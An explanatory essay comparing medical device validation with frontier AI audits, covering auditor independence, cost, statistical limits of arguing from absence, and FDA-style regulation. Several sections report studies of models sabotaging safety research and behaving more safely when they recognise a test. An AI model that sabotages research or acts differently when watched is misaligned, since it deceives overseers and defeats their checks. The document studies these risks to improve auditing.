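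METR works unpaid but needs good relationships with the companies to get access. One reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR acknowledged that the need for access affected the pilot's design and some of its own judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

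Auditors who do take payment have another reason to please the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial relationships, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Even with these measures, companies could still refuse access, which is METR's problem. A legal right of access would help more, but neither state law gives independent auditors one.

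### Cost, capacity and the decision to release

A new audit after every major update would be expensive for a small developer but not for a large one. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. At the estimated level 1 prices, auditing each one would have cost $1.5 million to $3 million. The higher figure is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which California counts a company as large.

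Time may be a bigger obstacle. The Code treats 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most evaluations, so five consecutive evaluations would take 100 business days, or about 40% of a working year. A developer could test something else while it waited, but could not fix minor faults quickly if every fix needed a new evaluation. Emergency repairs, such as OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery, would need an exception.

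There are also few qualified auditors. METR already skips some models because it lacks the capacity, and the Code lets developers go without outside evaluators if they can't find any. They must then account for the extra uncertainty, but they can still release the model. Brundage and colleagues consider quickly increasing the number of auditors one of the most urgent tasks, but warn that this must not lower their quality. Reusing evidence from similar models would save auditors time, but they could miss a change that no one had looked for.

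Periodic assessments, however, don't lead to a clear decision about a particular release. An FDA reviewer can refuse to clear a device, so the maker has to resolve the problem before selling it. METR's pilot, by contrast, described risks across four companies and was deliberately not tied to any product launch. A company could release a much more capable model the week after the assessment period ended without anyone having to decide whether the findings still applied.

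However, a test just before release comes too late for risks from internal use, and the company may face heavy commercial pressure to launch on time. It would make sense to combine regular assessments of the company with a specific check before each major release. The Code comes closest to this, because it requires continuous assessment as well as a completed report before a material change reaches the market. But the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

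## How clinical validation and frontier audits compare

Clinical validation and frontier audits differ in what they examine, what they try to show and who can act on the result:

| | Clinical validation | Frontier audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a device or prediction model | A model, a product built on it, or a whole company |
| Usual claim | The system is accurate on average at a defined task | The model lacks a dangerous capability or tendency |
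| Reference standard | Confirmed diagnoses and later outcomes | Proxy tasks and expert judgement |
| Population | Patients who meet stated criteria | Often undefined, because the assessor writes the scenarios |
| Assessor | The maker, university researchers or a hospital | The developer, a nonprofit, a company or a government institute |
| Who pays | The maker, a research funder or the hospital | The developer, donors or taxpayers |
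| Access | Outputs and patient records, rarely the model's internals | Anything from the public product to internal models, documents and staff |
| Power to stop a release | The regulator can refuse authorisation | The auditor has none |
| Duties afterwards | Complaint handling, incident reports, new applications for significant changes | Incident reports and updated assessments, under some laws and voluntary codes |

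A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer, but no test that direct can show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Auditors therefore use substitutes, which may measure the wrong thing. For example, a test about pathogens may only reflect general knowledge of microbiology, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Vadlamani and colleagues write that regulators have defined fairness numerically, as in the four-fifths rule for hiring, but that safety is much less well defined. Medical reference standards have faults too, since expert radiologists often disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia.

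Frontier developers also have more control over outside scrutiny. A device maker has to provide the evidence its regulator requests, while the Frontier Model Forum says frontier developers choose when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. These assessors may check the developer's own tests, apply different methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. They have no common technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare.

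### Measuring a frequency and arguing from absence

A clinical study usually estimates how often something happens in a population that researchers can sample. In Scotland, Mia detected 277 of 303 cancers, so its sensitivity was 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 94%. A larger sample would narrow the interval.

A frontier auditor often wants to show that a model can't or won't do something. Finding no example is good evidence only if the auditor would probably have found one. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous tendency, and s the probability that the audit would reveal it. If the audit never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the probability that the model still has the tendency is

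> π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If π is 10%, the result depends on s as follows:

| Chance that the audit would reveal the tendency | Probability that remains after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Researchers can measure the sensitivity of a cancer test on patients who have cancer. Auditors have few known dangerous models on which to test their methods, so they mostly have to judge an audit's sensitivity by how hard they tried to find problems. They can train a model to misbehave and check whether their methods catch it, but a tendency that arose by accident may be harder to find than one they trained into the model deliberately.

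The contrast between clinical validation and frontier audits is not absolute. METR's time horizon is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and a surgeon who reports an operation with no deaths is drawing a conclusion from the absence of a bad outcome, though the surgeon would have noticed a death.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research, a tendency that is much easier to miss. The team works with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In its simulations, four models acted as research assistants at an AI company and had chances to sabotage the research. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but the team read a subset of these and found only false alarms. The team confirmed no sabotage, but acknowledged that it might have missed a model that sabotages research only when confident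 that it won't be caught. The team could also read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

An audit's result can depend on which behavior it tests. In a later round, UK AISI again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. But when it tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. Its main evidence on the limits of the model's autonomous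 abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Medical regulators would call this post-market evidence, which isn't available on the day of release.

Later incidents can also weaken a claim that a problem is absent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, having previously rated it very low. Anthropic said it was less certain because of disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

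### Models that recognise tests

Doctors and patients may behave differently in a trial because they know that researchers are watching. A program that reads mammograms does not change its behavior when it is being studied, but a language model might, because tests are often worded differently from real requests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can spot a test when asked. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The c-statistic for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than each company's older ones.

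These figures also put a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts:

> TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − c))

A c-statistic of 0.89 implies a distance of at least 0.53. If an audit's test cases differed from real ones by that much, the worst-case bound on the failure rate in use would be at least 53 percentage points above the rate in the test, even for a model that did not respond to the difference. However, some of the distance comes from the choice of transcripts, because Li and colleagues found that the models' answers depended partly on which model had written the transcript.

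Models may also be recognising the format of familiar benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,733 prompts that separated format from context. The c-statistic of the best open model fell to 0.622, and several others that had done well on ordinary chats fell to about chance.

Being able to recognise a test is different from thinking about it unasked. In the sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues counted how often two Anthropic models mentioned that they might be in a test:

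| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In every model, internal activity in at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with a c-statistic above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The signal might partly reflect differences in topic and style between the test and real prompts, although the team had derived it from matched pairs of prompts to avoid this.

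Developers see the same problem in their newest models. Anthropic reported that mentions of being tested were significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant "and not always verbalized". According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

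### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models harmful requests wrapped in a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. They varied the clues that the models were being tested and collected 42,568 responses. The more a model's recognition of the test increased, the more its safety score tended to rise.

To test whether recognising an evaluation caused the safer behaviour, the team started each model's reasoning with a statement that it was being evaluated. Safety rates rose by 33% on average, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to 98%. So the belief can change behaviour a great deal, at least in some models. But the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary test, because a passing suspicion is a much weaker cue than an explicit statement.

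Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited the weights of three open models to make them more or less likely to mention a test. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edits either raised QwQ-32B's rate of mentioning a test from 22.9% to 54.7% or lowered it to zero, but they did not significantly change how often the models complied.

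In tool-use tasks, the edits did change behaviour. Models that were more aware of being tested carried out more harmful tasks when these were obviously hypothetical, perhaps because nothing real seemed to be at stake. With realistic data, the effect varied between models, and making Qwen3-32B less aware doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

The kind of test a model infers it is taking may explain some of these differences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning described the user as testing its boundaries. Researchers still disagree about the overall effect. Heidari and colleagues cite both *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect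 on Behaviour*, two papers from 2026.

For an auditor, the size of the problem depends on two differences. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in a share a of test cases and a share b of real ones. It fails at rate e₁ when it believes this and e₀ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

> failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (a − b) × (e₀ − e₁)

A hypothetical model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones. It fails 0.1% of the time when suspicious and 2% of the time otherwise. It therefore fails in 0.48% of test cases but 1.81% of real ones, nearly four times as often. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.48% more precisely. The two failure rates would be equal if the model were suspicious equally often in tests and real use, or if suspicion did not change how often it failed. Souly and colleagues make the related point that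 a test of a task can still be representative if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

Auditors can try to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished the imitation from real use 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did, perhaps because the task was suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise attributes models' awareness of being tested more to how plausible the task is than to how realistic the surroundings are.

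With access to a model's internals, auditors may be able to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code differently in tests than in use. After they altered its internal activity, it behaved in tests as it did in use. Strong alterations can damage a model, though. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from Qwen3-32B at some settings.

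### Medicine is less independent than it looks

Clinical validation is less independent than the comparison so far suggests. Device makers run many of the validation studies behind their applications, and the FDA mostly reviews what they submit instead of testing the devices itself. Makers also pay the agency fees for these reviews. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the Epic Sepsis Model before the first independent results, which showed a c-statistic of 0.63, came out.

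METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was in some ways more independent than this, because METR chose and ran the tests itself and took no payment. But unlike METR, the FDA can demand more data and refuse clearance if the maker doesn't provide it.

Medical regulators also rely heavily on similarity to older products, for example in the 510(k) route. Anthropic made a comparable argument for Claude Opus 4.6, saying that its training and capabilities were similar enough to those of Opus 4.5 that dangerous goals were very unlikely. METR replied that the changes were too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the new one. It wanted evidence from earlier experiments that changes of that size had not strongly affected alignment.

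### What each could borrow

Frontier auditors could more often define the population they are testing. Anthropic did this when it randomly sampled 9,000 requests that its staff had made to Claude Code and reran them with Opus 4.6. It flagged no sabotage. By the 3/n rule, this supports a sabotage rate of at most 0.03% on such requests, if they were independent and Anthropic's checks would have caught every case.

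Anthropic also wrote a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a reason to sabotage a piece of code, and the model never did. Auditors can't use this result to estimate the rate of sabotage in real use, because nobody knows how often real work resembles the scenario. But few of the 9,000 real requests are likely to have given the model such a strong reason for sabotage, so auditors need both kinds of test.

Auditors could also learn from how doctors check calibration. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a risk estimate of "very low but not negligible" wrong, and METR criticised Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about what long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Catastrophes are too rare to calibrate against, but auditors could give probabilities for more common events, such as a successful jailbreak within a month, and build up a record over many models.

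Anthropic's report already contains a version of the medical change plan, a list of the claims that must stay true for its conclusions to cover other models in the near future. METR proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. To work like a change plan, the list would also need tests and pass marks for each expected change, and approval from someone outside Anthropic.

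Device makers, in turn, could search harder for failures, since validation samples mostly contain ordinary cases. Deliberately testing Mia on unfamiliar machines might have revealed, before the Scottish study, that its preset threshold could lead it to recall 47.7% of women. Worst-case tests can identify conditions to exclude or monitor, though they don't estimate how often a device will fail.

Access to a model's internals would help too. Researchers had to match patients carefully to find out that the hip-fracture model depended on hospital routine. With the model's weights, they could also have looked for signs that it represented the scanner type, and tested whether removing that information changed its predictions.

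Regulators could also handle redactions the way METR did. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report, assessed the reasons for removing them, and stated that the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. A hospital that reads a device's public summary can't tell whether the FDA saw the details about test patients that the summary omits.

### Should frontier AI have its own FDA?

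Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a specialist American regulator that would review some algorithms before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. It proposed that developers should have to prove safety, with approval before release and further scrutiny afterwards.

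Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI because the product is hard to define, many possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and several companies may share in developing and deploying one system. They still think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

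Defining the product is a serious problem because a provider can update a frontier model several times a year, while a drug's formula does not change that often. The FDA also authorises a medical device for a stated use, whereas people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly contrasts frontier AI with cars and aeroplanes, which entered much better defined domains. A regulator could approve each high-risk use separately, as the FDA does for devices, but this would not cover dangers unrelated to any particular use.

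An unapproved drug does little harm in a laboratory, but approving an AI model just before sale would be too late to prevent sabotage inside the company or theft of the model. A regulator would have to step in before the company starts using the model internally.

If models can detect tests and behave differently during them, formal approval could lead people to trust weak evidence too much. But a company that can't sell a model without good evidence has a strong reason to pay for better tests. When Congress first required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked, in 1962, many still relied on doctors' testimonials.

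A more limited rule could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a developer to show, before a major release, that it had let outside assessors test the exact version it planned to release and had answered their questions about training and known incidents. A regulator could check both without a reliable test for hidden goals.
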